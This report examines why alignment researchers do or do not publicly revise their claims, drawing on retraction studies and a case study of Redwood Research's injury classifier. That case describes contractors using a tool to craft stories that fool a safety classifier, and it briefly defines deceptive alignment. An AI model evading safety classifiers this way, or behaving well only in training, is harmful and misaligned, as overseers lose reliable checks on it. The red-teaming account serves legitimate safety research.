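# Incentives for and against publicly revising alignment research claims

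## What does it mean to revise an alignment claim publicly, and when does it pay?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to detect when they are pursuing something else. Some of it is mathematics about idealized agents, but much of it is experimental. For example, researchers might train a language model to avoid some kind of output, or look inside a network for the cause of a behavior. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, or independently. Much of the field is divided into research agendas, each centered on one method or idea that its supporters expect to help make AI safe.

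Alignment research is often first published informally, in a forum post, blog post or preprint that no peer reviewer has seen. Some of its claims turn out to be wrong or overstated, as in every science. A journal can formally retract a paper to notify readers that they should no longer rely on it, but a forum has no editor with that job. Researchers can correct the record themselves through a public revision, which is a statement, open to the original readers, in which authors withdraw, weaken or correct their own claim. Usually nobody can compel them to make one, so whether they do depends largely on what they expect to gain or lose.

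### Where alignment research appears, and what authors can change afterwards

Venues differ in how easily authors can change a text after release and how easily readers can tell that it has changed.

LessWrong is a public discussion site, founded in 2009, whose users try to improve their reasoning. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for alignment research, which opened in beta in July 2018 and officially that October. In a passage quoted in the project's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal instead. They chose a forum because they thought it could do peer review faster and more comprehensively.

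Posting is quick. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members can publish without review. Everyone else waits up to three days for a decision, but the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* says the submission goes live on LessWrong in the meantime, where anyone can discuss it and the author can keep editing it. Members' posts also appear automatically on LessWrong.

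*New versions of posts in Map and Territory and How To*, a post by a LessWrong developer, describes the site's version history. A small icon beside a post's date opens its past versions, but a reader has to think to click it. An edit can count as a patch (such as a typo fix, which nobody is notified about), a minor update that adds information, or a major update that marks older comments as outdated. At the time of writing, the system covered only the posts from two books, and the developer planned to extend it to all authors.

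AI companies also publish alignment results on their own blogs, where they decide how to handle revisions. A company can correct, annotate or remove a post, and outsiders will notice only if the company marks the change or someone kept a copy.

Authors can easily revise a paper on arXiv, the server that carries most machine learning preprints, but they can't hide the change. According to *To replace an article*, each replacement creates a new version with its own date, and the old versions stay public so that authors can't backdate their changes. arXiv also asks authors to say what they changed, because readers who get no explanation "will generally assume the worst". From the sixth version on, the daily emails to subscribers no longer list the changes. Authors can append an erratum or correct the text itself, according to *Submission Version Availability*. Nobody can completely remove an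 announced paper, but its authors can withdraw it. *Withdrawing an article* explains that the withdrawal becomes the newest version and shows the author's reason in place of a download, while the earlier full texts remain available.

Some alignment preprints are later published at machine learning conferences, where papers are much harder to change. NeurIPS, one of the largest, allows authors to make minor changes for a short period after the conference (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). PMLR, which publishes the proceedings of many conferences, lets anyone submit a fix for a clear typo on a paper's web page, but an author who finds a mistake in the PDF needs the volume editor's permission to correct it (*Frequently Asked Questions*). Corrections are easier in language processing, where the ACL Anthology, the field's conference archive, accepts errata and revised PDFs and publishes a short summary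 of what changed (*Requesting Corrections*). At the other extreme, the engineering publisher IEEE responded to a case in visualization research by saying there was "no mechanism for publishing corrections" to a conference paper (*IEEE's refusal to issue corrections*, 2020). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine learning conferences in general lack robust processes for correcting the flawed papers that reviewers let through.

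Alignment researchers have also begun to set up their own journal. The Alignment Journal started inviting selected authors in 2026, and submissions are due to open to everyone in October. Its editors will treat each published article as an unchanging version of record, but they require a public preprint, so authors will normally have a copy they can still amend.

### Forms of revision, from the weakest to the strongest

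The weakest thing an author can do about a doubtful claim is a silent edit, such as softening a sentence or changing a number. It hardly counts as public revision, because the author doesn't announce the change, and people who have already read the post go on believing the old version.

A dated note at the top of the original counts as a revision, though a small one. It leaves the text unchanged but lets new readers see what the authors now think of it. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, added such a note to a 2022 post after its researchers came to see the post's tone as too positive. A follow-up post has more room for new experiments or an account of what went wrong, and it appears in readers' feeds as something new. But someone who reaches the original through an old link may never learn of the follow-up, so a careful author also adds a note to the original.

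Sometimes authors stop believing their claim but cannot show that it is false. They may remember choices in the analysis that they would not defend today, or they may have tried the experiment again in private and seen it fail. In a statement of lost confidence, they admit this publicly. Such a statement concedes more than most follow-ups do, because it concerns the main claim, and it rests on less evidence.

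When researchers abandon a research agenda, they give up the expectation behind a whole series of papers. This is a large revision when they announce it and explain their reasons. Abandoning an agenda is also the easiest revision to make without telling anybody, because the researchers can simply stop posting and move to another project. Others building on the same idea then have to guess whether the founders stopped believing in it or just lost interest.

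Formal retraction is the strongest form of public revision, and it requires an institution. *Post-Publication Corrections & Critiques*, a policy of the journal publisher INFORMS, distinguishes retractions from corrections, which leave a paper's main point intact. Authors generally initiate corrections. The publisher lists both serious error and research misconduct among the common reasons for retraction. This mixture is the source of retraction stigma, the loss of standing that authors suffer or fear because people associate retractions with misconduct. A retracted paper normally remains available. ACM, the computing society, removes papers from its digital library only in the most serious circumstances, such as a court order, and keeps the citation page even then.

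People still disagree about how readily machine learning conferences should retract papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes an argument over at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 that each contained at least one hallucinated reference. Some people would retract such papers, and others would let the authors correct them.

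Nobody has the authority to formally retract a forum post. The nearest equivalent in informal publishing is withdrawal from arXiv, which is normally the author's decision. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers from all fields and sorted the authors' comments into ten kinds of reason, ranging from critical errors to policy violations. Authors also withdraw papers for housekeeping, such as after merging one into another. A reader therefore learns little about fault from the word "withdrawn" and has to read the comment.

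### Revising one's own claim and refuting someone else's

All of these acts concern the author's own claim. A negative result is a finding that a method does not work, or does no better than a simpler alternative, and it can also concern other people's work. A critic who shows that someone else's method performs worse than its baseline (the simple existing method used for comparison) has no mistake of their own to admit and may get a paper out of it. A negative result is also a revision when researchers retest their own method and report that it failed.

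The distinction matters because most of the new outlets mainly help critics. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier research. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its May newsletter that it would try out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track. The challenge has for years been the main outlet for studies that rerun published work. Entrants must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR. The NeurIPS handbook also has a "Negative Results" category for submissions, with a warning that the bar will be high. The editors of the Alignment Journal say they want more negative results, including refutations of published work, but they will decline interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

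An author could use some of these outlets to report a failure of their own, but none of them does much to make the admission less damaging. For an author with a doubtful claim, they mainly raise the chance that someone else will report the problem first.

### The author's sum

A researcher who comes to believe that a claim they published is wrong loses nothing by staying silent unless someone else finds the error and makes it public. If the probability of that, the exposure risk, is q and the author's resulting loss is E, the expected value of staying silent is −qE.

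Revising brings some credit for the correction, G. It takes time, T, which covers rerunning the experiment, writing the note and, at a journal, dealing with the editor. It also brings a loss from the admission itself, A. The value of revising is G − T − A, and the author does better by revising when that exceeds −qE. Rearranged:

G + qE > T + A

This model is a way to keep the considerations separate, not a law of behavior. It puts hours and reputation in the same unit. It also assumes that the author already knows about the error, that an author who revises first avoids E entirely, and that conscience plays no part, though for many researchers it does. Nobody appears to have measured the five quantities for alignment researchers, and every number in the following table is invented.

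| Invented case | G | q | E | T | A | G + qE | T + A | Better for the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Silence |
| Informal, readers check | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Revision |
| Informal, hardly anyone checks | 2 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | Silence |

In the journal case, the author faces an editor, a formal notice and some retraction stigma, and gets little credit for revising. The left side is 4 and the right side is 7, so the author does better by staying silent. If the same error is on a forum, the author can write a note in an afternoon, the admission hurts less, and readers give more credit for it. The left side is then 5 and the right side is 3, so the author does better by revising. In the last row, the author has the same advantages, but q drops from 0.3 to 0.05 because hardly anyone examines the work. The left side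 falls to 2.5, and the author again does better by staying silent.

Solving for q shows that revision is worthwhile when the exposure risk is above (T + A − G) / E. With these numbers, the threshold is 0.6 for the journal author and 0.1 for the forum author. At any given level of scrutiny, informality makes an author more willing to correct a claim. But informality can also reduce scrutiny, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

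The incentive to revise a claim publicly may vary even within one website. The people planning the Alignment Journal describe the feedback on informally reviewed safety research as "extremely uneven", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. If they are right, a famous post is more likely to get close scrutiny than an obscure one on the same forum. Public revisions would then probably cluster around well-known claims, and a reader who counted them would learn little about the errors in everything else.

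E also probably grows if it comes out that the author knew about the error and kept quiet. A may be larger for a company with a public reputation than for a student. Evidence from other sciences bears on how large A is for an individual.

Neither side of the inequality includes the benefit to readers. Suppose ten people are each spending six months on work that relies on a false result. A prompt correction could save them up to five years of labor together. Yet in the last row of the table, the author falls short by 0.5 whether the correction saves readers five years or an afternoon. The readers' benefit reaches the author only indirectly, mainly through G, to the extent that readers, employers or funders reward the author for correcting the record.

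### The two opposing cases

The case that informal publishing makes correction easier rests mostly on T, A and G. An author can annotate a post without asking anyone's permission, and no official notice puts an honest mistake in the same category as fraud. Community norms also help, because people on LessWrong praise changing one's mind in public, so a good correction may even raise the author's standing. q doesn't have to be low either. Comments appear directly under the claim, often from people who know the subject, and the author can answer them there within hours, where a journal might take months. On this view, the forum's founders were right to expect faster and more comprehensive review than a journal could give, and researchers in the field should correct themselves more readily than scientists who must go through an editor.

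Other features of alignment research discourage public revision. Claims can spread without review, and authors don't have to answer critics afterwards. Checking a stranger's post in depth takes days of expert time, which institutions generally do not reward, so q may be close to zero for most claims. Admitting an error can also hurt an author even when there is no formal retraction. Researchers compete for grants and jobs, and may fear that a rival who admits less will look stronger. An organization that has presented a result as progress on safety has its own reputation to protect. While an agenda is fashionable, the people best placed to discover that its central method does not work do not welcome that finding. An author who does want to correct the text can edit it silently, which avoids admitting the error but leaves earlier readers unaware of the correction.

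## Does admitting an error damage a researcher's reputation?

One argument for informal publishing is that it spares authors the stigma of a formal retraction. This is only an advantage if admitting an error in a journal damages the author's reputation. All the evidence on that comes from other sciences, mostly biomedicine and psychology, where retractions leave a public record and researchers can follow what happens to the authors.

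### Citations after a retraction

Researchers can test whether a retraction hurts an author's reputation by tracking citations to the author's earlier, unretracted papers. The quality of those papers hasn't changed, so if other scientists start citing them less after the retraction, they probably trust the author less.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) estimated how a retraction affects citations to its authors' earlier papers, using the Web of Science, a citation database covering all fields. They excluded authors with several retractions, leaving 667 retracted papers whose 1,737 authors had written 45,039 earlier papers. For each earlier paper, they looked for two control papers from the same field and publication year with almost the same citation history up to the retraction, one cited slightly more and one slightly less. They estimated the penalty as the gap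 in citations that opened between the earlier papers and their controls after the retraction.

Lu and colleagues found that the size of the penalty depended on who had reported the problem. When someone other than the authors reported it, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 6.9% a year on average, compared with the controls. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors reported the error to the journal themselves, there was no statistically significant loss. The estimate for five years later was close to zero, and citations had, if anything, risen at first.

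The 6.9% loss adds up because these authors had about 26 earlier papers each. An author whose error someone else had reported lost about 2.4 citations a year across those papers, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the average retracted paper lost. After five years, the loss on the earlier papers had grown to 5.4 citations a year. It extended to papers published up to ten years before the retraction.

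Retracted papers lost most of their citations whether or not the authors had reported the error themselves. Five or more years later, citations were down by 86.2% for papers with self-reported errors and by 81.5% for the others. That can be a serious loss for an author who has written only three papers.

Confessing may not protect every author from the wider penalty. Authors choose whether to report their errors, and someone who mislabeled a sample can explain the error much more easily than someone who invented the data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported errors may have been more innocuous. Some of the difference between the two groups is probably due to what the authors had done wrong, rather than to who reported it. Self-reporting also accounted for only 312 of the 1,423 retractions in the database (21.9%), so a small penalty for these authors would be harder to detect.

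### Honest mistakes and misconduct

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, looked at the cause of the retraction. They compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a retracted paper with 759 who had published in the same issue of the same journal. They excluded earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because scientists might cite those less after losing faith in the idea rather than in the author. Citations to the remaining papers fell by 10.7% and showed no sign of recovering in the following ten years.

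The drop was 17.6% after retractions for misconduct and 8.2% after retractions for honest mistakes, which were mostly things like contaminated samples. In one case, researchers studying dragonfly vision realized that they had analyzed the genes of a butterfly.

The 8.2% average loss for honest mistakes may be compatible with the finding that authors lose nothing when they report their own errors, because the two studies classify retractions differently. When an outsider exposes an honest mistake, Azoulay and colleagues would count it as a mistake, while Lu and colleagues would group it with the frauds, among the retractions that the authors had not reported. The average could therefore combine a larger loss for authors whose mistakes others exposed with little or no loss for those who came forward. The two studies also covered different populations and chose their controls differently, so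 their results may simply conflict.

Azoulay and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which readers update their beliefs about the author. Suppose that every scientist is either reliable or unreliable, and that readers think this one is reliable with probability p. Unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, Bayes' rule gives the readers' new belief:

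p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)α)

Suppose readers think a researcher is 80% likely to be reliable, then learn that one of the researcher's papers is flawed. If unreliable researchers are twice as likely as reliable ones to publish such a paper, the readers' estimate falls to 67%. If they are six times as likely, it falls to 40%. Readers cite the researcher's old papers less because they now think the researcher was probably less careful, or less honest, all along. They react more strongly to misconduct than to honest error because they take it to be stronger evidence of unreliability.

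A very strong reputation gives some protection in this model. With the same α of 6, readers' trust in an author who starts at 0.98 falls only to 0.89. This may partly explain why a retraction need not ruin an outstanding career. American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* (2025) counted 22 Nobel laureates who had retracted a total of 41 papers.

The most-cited quarter of authors lost about 17% of citations to their earlier work after a retraction for misconduct, compared with about 8% after a retraction for a mistake. Less-cited authors lost 9% to 10% in either case. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the comparison across all four groups is statistically shaky. They suggest publicity as one explanation for the larger loss, because fraud by a famous scientist makes the news and honest mistakes almost never do.

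Their model can also be extended to authors who report their own errors, although they don't extend it this way. Careful scientists make fewer errors, but they are also more likely to recheck their work and report what they find. If these tendencies cancel out, careful and careless scientists self-report equally often, so α is 1 and readers have no reason to change their minds about an author who comes forward. If careful scientists self-report more often, α is below 1 and the author's reputation improves. That would fit what Lu and colleagues found, but so would the simpler explanation that people mostly report harmless errors.

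### Researchers who stop publishing

A scientist can keep all their citations and still lose a job or a grant. Charles Glueck, a cholesterol researcher whose case opens the paper by Azoulay and colleagues, had to resign his university post after the US National Institutes of Health censured him for misconduct in 1987. He found another position and was still doing research in 2014, but never received funding from the institutes again. His case is extreme, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such losses. They also excluded students and postdocs, who have the least reputation to protect them.

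Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, included junior authors. They linked the database of Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retracted research, to publication records, which gave them 4,578 papers that journals or conferences had retracted between 1990 and 2015, with 14,579 authors. Two of the three researchers had been through a retraction themselves, which they say inspired the study.

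The study counted authors as having left scientific publishing at their last paper or at the start of an unusually long gap. Among the authors who left, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. That percentage excludes everyone who was still publishing when the data ended in 2020, so it overstates the risk of leaving. Of the 12,742 authors who hadn't left well before the retraction, 2,400 (about 19%) left around the time of the retraction.

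The authors who stopped publishing when their paper was retracted were mostly beginners. On average, they had been publishing for 2.5 years and had about 5 papers, while those who stayed had been publishing for 13.4 years and had 69. Many were presumably students, who often stop after a paper or two even without a retraction. Memon and colleagues therefore matched 2,743 of the authors who had a retraction with similar scientists who didn't, and found that those with a retraction still left earlier. In a separate statistical model that accounted for gender, field and experience, an author's estimated yearly rate of leaving was almost six times as high after the retraction as before it.

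The retraction may not have caused every early exit. Some authors published their last paper in the year before the retraction notice appeared. The journal's investigation may have already begun, but these authors may also have stopped publishing for other reasons.

Publicity seems to make the damage worse. About three quarters of the retracted papers received no online attention in the six months before or after the retraction. Where there was more attention, the gap between retracted authors and their matches was wider. This finding depends on comparing each author with someone at a similar career stage, because in the raw numbers highly publicized retractions made up only 2% of cases among authors who left, compared with 4% among those who stayed. The wider gap may also partly reflect what the authors had done, since egregious misconduct attracts more coverage.

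The evidence is less clear on how much an honest explanation helps. Among authors who eventually stopped publishing, about 41% of those with a paper retracted for a mistake stopped around the time of the retraction, compared with 43% for misconduct and 49% for plagiarism. These are raw figures, and they don't separate authors who reported their own mistakes from those whose mistakes someone else found.

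Memon and colleagues read 1,250 retraction notices and classified 48% of them as author-led, more than twice the share of self-reported retractions in the Web of Science study. The two numbers probably measure different things, because an author-led retraction can be voluntary, or the author may have asked for it under pressure after a critic found the problem.

Authors who kept publishing after a retraction kept more of their collaborators over the next five years, and gained more new ones, than similar scientists without a retraction. This held whether the authors or the journal had led the retraction. The collaborators they kept were on average less senior and less productive, but Memon and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind when the cause was a mistake. They suggest that peers may see a self-retraction as a sign of integrity, though they did not test this. The comparison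 leaves out everyone who had stopped publishing.

Coauthors of the same paper can face unequal consequences. Azoulay and colleagues discuss a study by Jin and others in which senior authors mostly escaped unharmed while their junior coauthors often suffered severely. However, that study excluded self-reported errors. The large studies provide little evidence about what happens to students who report a serious mistake in their own first paper.

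### What scientists fear, and how they judge each other

Researchers deciding whether to admit an error must act on the penalty they expect. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) tested whether scientists overestimate this penalty. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding. Some participants imagined this happening to a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others to a prominent finding by someone else. In the scenario, the original scientist then posted online, either conceding that they seemed to have been wrong or insisting that the effect was real.

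Participants rated the damage to the original scientist's reputation on 15 questions, such as whether people would suspect the scientist's other work or avoid collaborating. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse:

| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits being wrong | Scientist does not admit it | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.87 |
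| Another scientist's | 2.09 | 2.38 | 2.24 |

Participants expected to be judged more harshly for a failed replication (2.87) than they judged other scientists (2.24). They judged others less harshly for admitting the error (2.09) than for not admitting it (2.38), but expected an admission to make almost no difference to how they themselves would be judged. They mainly feared the failed replication and didn't realize that conceding would help.

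Suspicion was the one exception. Participants thought that admitting they were wrong would make colleagues more suspicious of their other work (3.04 against 2.86), but they were less suspicious of someone else who admitted an error (2.05 against 2.27). Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

In all of these scenarios, somebody else had already published the failure, so the scientist could not be the first to disclose it. In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) studied a situation closer to that of an author who alone knows about a problem. They told 4,786 US adults about a Researcher X who had published an interesting result and then failed to replicate it. If X published the failure, average ratings of X's ability and ethics rose by 0.26 and 0.44 standard deviations,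 respectively. If X dismissed the failure, they fell by 0.34 and 0.29. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers.

The comparison slightly overstates how much honesty helps X's reputation. Participants knew about the dismissed failure because they read about it in the survey. X's real colleagues would not know about it, so X would keep the reputation that came with the original result unless someone found out. Publishing would still help X's reputation more than dismissing the failure, but by less than in the survey, and X would also have to do the work of writing it up.

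Earning colleagues' respect is also different from getting a job. Ebersole and colleagues asked the same researchers to compare a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain ones. Most of those who expressed a preference thought the scientist with certain results was better and more ethical, but that the one with exciting results was more likely to get a job and keep it. Someone who withdraws an exciting claim may therefore earn respect but lose the result that would have impressed a hiring committee.

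Both surveys asked about imagined cases, and respondents may have said what they think a good scientist should feel. Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited many of their participants through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been overrepresented. Their survey also had no neutral condition in which the finding held up, so it could show that scientists overestimate the damage from a failed replication but not that the damage is zero.

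### A prize for coming forward

Accounts from people who have corrected their own work are mostly reassuring. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research integrity, interviewed 14 authors who had retracted papers for honest mistakes between 2010 and 2015. According to The Publication Plan's *Forgive and forget* (2017), they reported no negative consequences, even though most had wanted only a correction and the journal had insisted on a retraction. Fanelli thinks researchers underestimate how forgiving their colleagues are because the media concentrate on fraud. Other researchers may have fared worse, since he interviewed only 14.

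In March 2026, the Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit that runs Retraction Watch, launched the Ctrl-Z Award, which gives $2,500 to each winning scientist or team that finds substantial errors in their own published work and acts to correct them. The center's director, Ivan Oransky, said in *Announcing ‘The Ctrl-Z Award’ to honor researchers who correct the scientific record* (2026) that admitting errors carries a lot of stigma but that people who correct their own work typically keep their reputation. If he is right, much of the problem is a mistaken belief that admitting an error damages a researcher's reputation, and publicizing good outcomes could help change that belief.

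The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) gave the first junior prize to Alyssa Smith, who had found a small mathematical mistake in her paper six months after it came out. She was in the last year of her PhD and looking for a job. While fixing the mistake, she found a much worse error in the code that collected the data. A new analysis supported her original conclusion, but so much had changed that the paper had to be retracted. Smith, who is now an assistant professor, said her first instinct was "to make sure as few people as possible knew", and that she had wished she could talk to someone who had been through the same.

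The senior winner, Kate Laskowski, retracted three papers after finding that data from a collaborator had been fabricated. She had thought the retractions might end her career, but her colleagues supported her.

Pamela Ronald, a plant scientist who had retracted two influential papers more than a decade earlier because of a mislabeled bacterial strain, received a special commendation. Her case shows that stigma is only part of what makes retraction difficult. The journalist Virginia Gewin reported that Ronald's group spent 18 months testing and retesting before Ronald was certain that she had to retract the papers. Ronald also worried about what retraction would mean for current and former members of her laboratory.

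These stories show that coming forward can go well, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. According to Retraction Watch's *The Ctrl-Z Award*, scientists can't nominate themselves for the prize, so every candidate has at least one colleague willing to write on their behalf. A student who reported an error, failed to find a job and left research is less likely to have such a colleague. Oransky himself once praised a group at the Scripps Research Institute for retracting two papers "at their own professional expense", as Grens reported in *Mea Culpa Retractions*. The prize may still encourage people in Smith's position, who will at least know whom to ask for advice.

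### What changes when nobody can issue a retraction

In journals, the measured penalty falls mainly on authors whose errors other people expose. Fear of that penalty can also deter other authors from correcting their work, including those who made an honest mistake but know about retractions mostly from news of fraud. Informal publishing could reduce this fear, because authors can correct a forum post without a formal retraction. But if journal authors already lose little by reporting their own errors, publishing on a forum spares authors little actual damage to their reputation.

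Informal publication may also remove a reason to admit an error. In the earlier model, the measured citation losses are part of E, the author's loss if someone else exposes the error. A critic can point out the errors in a forum post in the comments, but no editor will then attach an official notice to the author's name. If this makes exposure less damaging, authors risk less by staying silent.

Suppose that E is only 3 instead of 10 for the invented forum author whose readers do check, because forums have no formal retractions. G + qE then falls from 5 to 2.9, just below the 3 that the author loses by admitting the error, so the author does slightly better by keeping quiet. It is unknown how much a public refutation on a forum harms an alignment researcher. It could do more harm than a retraction if everyone the researcher hopes to work with reads the same site.

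## Which obstacles to correction does informal publishing remove?

Fear for their reputation is one of several reasons researchers leave doubtful claims uncorrected. The best evidence on the other reasons comes from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They invited psychologists to publicly disown their own findings and, in a separate anonymous survey, asked scientists from several fields why they hadn't done so. None of this concerns alignment research, but the scientists' reasons are specific enough to compare with what a forum or blog offers.

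### Thirteen statements and a survey

The project grew out of a Facebook discussion about Dana Carney, a psychologist who had posted a statement online saying she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped report. The organizers asked other psychologists for similar statements, but accepted only those in which the author doubted a paper's central result, mainly because of flaws in its design, analysis or theory, and took responsibility for the errors. Psychologists whose only reason for doubt was that other laboratories had failed to replicate their work did not qualify, because the organizers wanted the cases where admitting the problem would carry the most stigma.

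The project's website had around 4,700 page views, and public comments were overwhelmingly positive. Even so, the organizers received statements on only six papers between December 2017 and July 2018. They got seven more after posting a preprint about the project.

Other people could have found some of these errors without a confession. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine retracted a paper after a colleague, who wanted to use their open data in a workshop, questioned their statistical model. But in seven of the 13 statements, researchers admitted to some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the favorable ones. Stefan Schmukle, for example, had two versions of a psychological test and two ways of measuring finger lengths, so he could calculate four correlations. Only one was statistically significant, and he reported only that one. At the time he had reasons for preferring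 those two measures. He now thinks the result is very likely a false positive, but nobody could have learned about the other three correlations from the paper.

Of the 316 scientists who completed the survey, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether their case counted. Among those who had lost confidence, 56% blamed a mistake or a shortcoming in the researchers' judgment, and 28% took primary responsibility for the error.

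Researchers had made their loss of confidence public in only 17% of these cases, mostly in a later publication, a conference talk or a social media post, none of which was directly linked to the original article.

Rohrer and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook pages, mailing lists and Twitter, and they warn that the sample isn't representative. People who doubt their own work may be more likely to respond. But about 12% of the 316 respondents, or some 38 people, had a case that met the project's strict conditions, roughly three times the 13 cases that researchers submitted publicly.

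### What a forum changes about the reasons for silence

Respondents who had kept their doubts private could give several reasons. The percentages in the table below are from the survey, and the last two columns are this report's own analysis.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share | Effect of a forum or blog | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure enough that the finding was wrong | 68% | Reduces | Authors can post a tentative doubt, but they are no surer than before |
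| The finding had drawn little attention | 46% | Leaves | An obscure post seems as little worth correcting as an obscure paper |
| Coauthors' feelings | 33% | Leaves | The coauthors' names are still on the claim |
| No appropriate venue | 25% | Removes | The correction can appear on the original page |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% | Reduces | Authors can choose any format and copy earlier examples |
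| Worry about how others would see it | 24% | Reduces | There is no retraction notice, but readers still see the admission |

Informal publishing removes only one obstacle outright, the lack of a venue, and three other reasons for staying silent were more common. Even if everyone who mentioned the lack of a venue had gone public, the share of cases on public record would have risen from 17% to about 38%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the average silent respondent gave more than two reasons (the six percentages add up to 221%), and someone who also worried about a coauthor might have stayed silent anyway.

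The researchers who complained about venues may have meant that no available outlet would reach the people who had read the original paper. They could already have used a blog or a preprint server, and many of them had found the survey through social media. A forum reaches those readers better because the author can put the correction where the claim is. Rohrer and colleagues propose something similar for journals: versioned articles, author's notes closely linked to the original, and a separate label such as "voluntary withdrawal" for retractions that authors initiate.

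The first entry in the table is the most debatable. Researchers often can't tell whether a doubt is justified until they have repeated the experiment, and that takes as long for a forum post as for a journal article. But they need less certainty to publish on a forum. A journal editor will want to know whether the result is wrong, whereas forum readers will accept a post that says the author has less confidence in the result and explains why. Researchers could therefore publish some doubts on a forum that would never lead to a journal correction.

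Rohrer and colleagues also mention that correcting old work takes time away from new work, which other scientists are more likely to count as a contribution, though this obstacle was not among the survey's main answers. Researchers who have tried to correct or retract their papers have also faced delays and reluctance from journals. Informal publishing removes the need to negotiate with a journal, but it doesn't reduce the time the new analysis takes.

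### Redwood's claim about adversarial training

In May 2022, the nonprofit Redwood Research published a preprint and a forum post about an attempt to stop a language model from ever producing a certain kind of output. The post was overly positive, and Redwood later added a note to it. The case is unusually well documented for alignment research.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a system to continue stories without injuring the characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. If the estimate was above a strict threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The injuries stood in for catastrophes that a future AI system must not cause even once.

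Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Redwood's contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier accepted as harmless, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. Redwood later gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of the chance of injury. The researchers retrained the classifier on these passages and measured how much harder it had become to fool.

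The most impressive figure in the abstract was a fall in the rate of injurious sentences from about 2.4% without the classifier to 0.003% with it. But that classifier had no adversarial training. It was reliable because the researchers could set a very strict threshold without making the stories noticeably worse. Adversarial training brought the estimated rate to 0.002%, which was not a measurable improvement. In a test on about 100,000 passages, the best classifier missed two injuries and the worst missed three.

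Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to find a passage that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. The abstract said that training "significantly increased" robustness to the attacks used in it. The forum post went further and presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment substantially less likely. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, which it acts on later.

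Redwood also listed the tool among the preprint's main contributions and reported that, in an informal experiment, it had increased the rate at which contractors produced adversarial examples tenfold. According to the forum post, finding one failure of the original classifier by checking random sentences would require labeling about 30,000 of them, at a cost of around $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

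### Questions from readers, and an interview

All of these figures were in the announcement, and readers soon used them to question its tone. One commenter asked whether the project had worked, since adversarial training had only doubled the effort needed to find a failure and he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, who comments on the forum as dmz, called this an excellent question and wished the post had said more about it. Ziegler thought the team had made real progress on defense but had also hoped for more. He repeated the estimate that the tool made attacks about ten times faster, adding that Redwood hadn't measured this as rigorously.

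Another comment pointed out a missing baseline. The $10,000 figure was for random sampling and the $8 figure was for people using a tool, so comparing them couldn't show how much the tool contributed. People trying to fool the classifier without the tool would presumably also do far better than chance.

Ziegler was more critical of the results in a podcast interview published on 21 August, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). When Filan asked how good they were, he called them "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. He said adversarial training hadn't improved reliability on ordinary inputs at all. It had helped against the kinds of attack used in training, though less than one might hope, and the team had probably made little progress against some other attacks.

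### The September revision

The formal revision followed on 17 September, about four months after the announcement. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote for the team that they had fallen well short of their target, a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. They still found failures by random sampling, and adversarial training had neither reduced their rate nor eliminated the worst ones.

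The post also reported experiments the team ran after the paper came out. Using the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but which the classifier gave only a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough for the system to accept it. The contractors' examples were mostly borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat slit the day before, so the classifier had never trained on anything this blatant.

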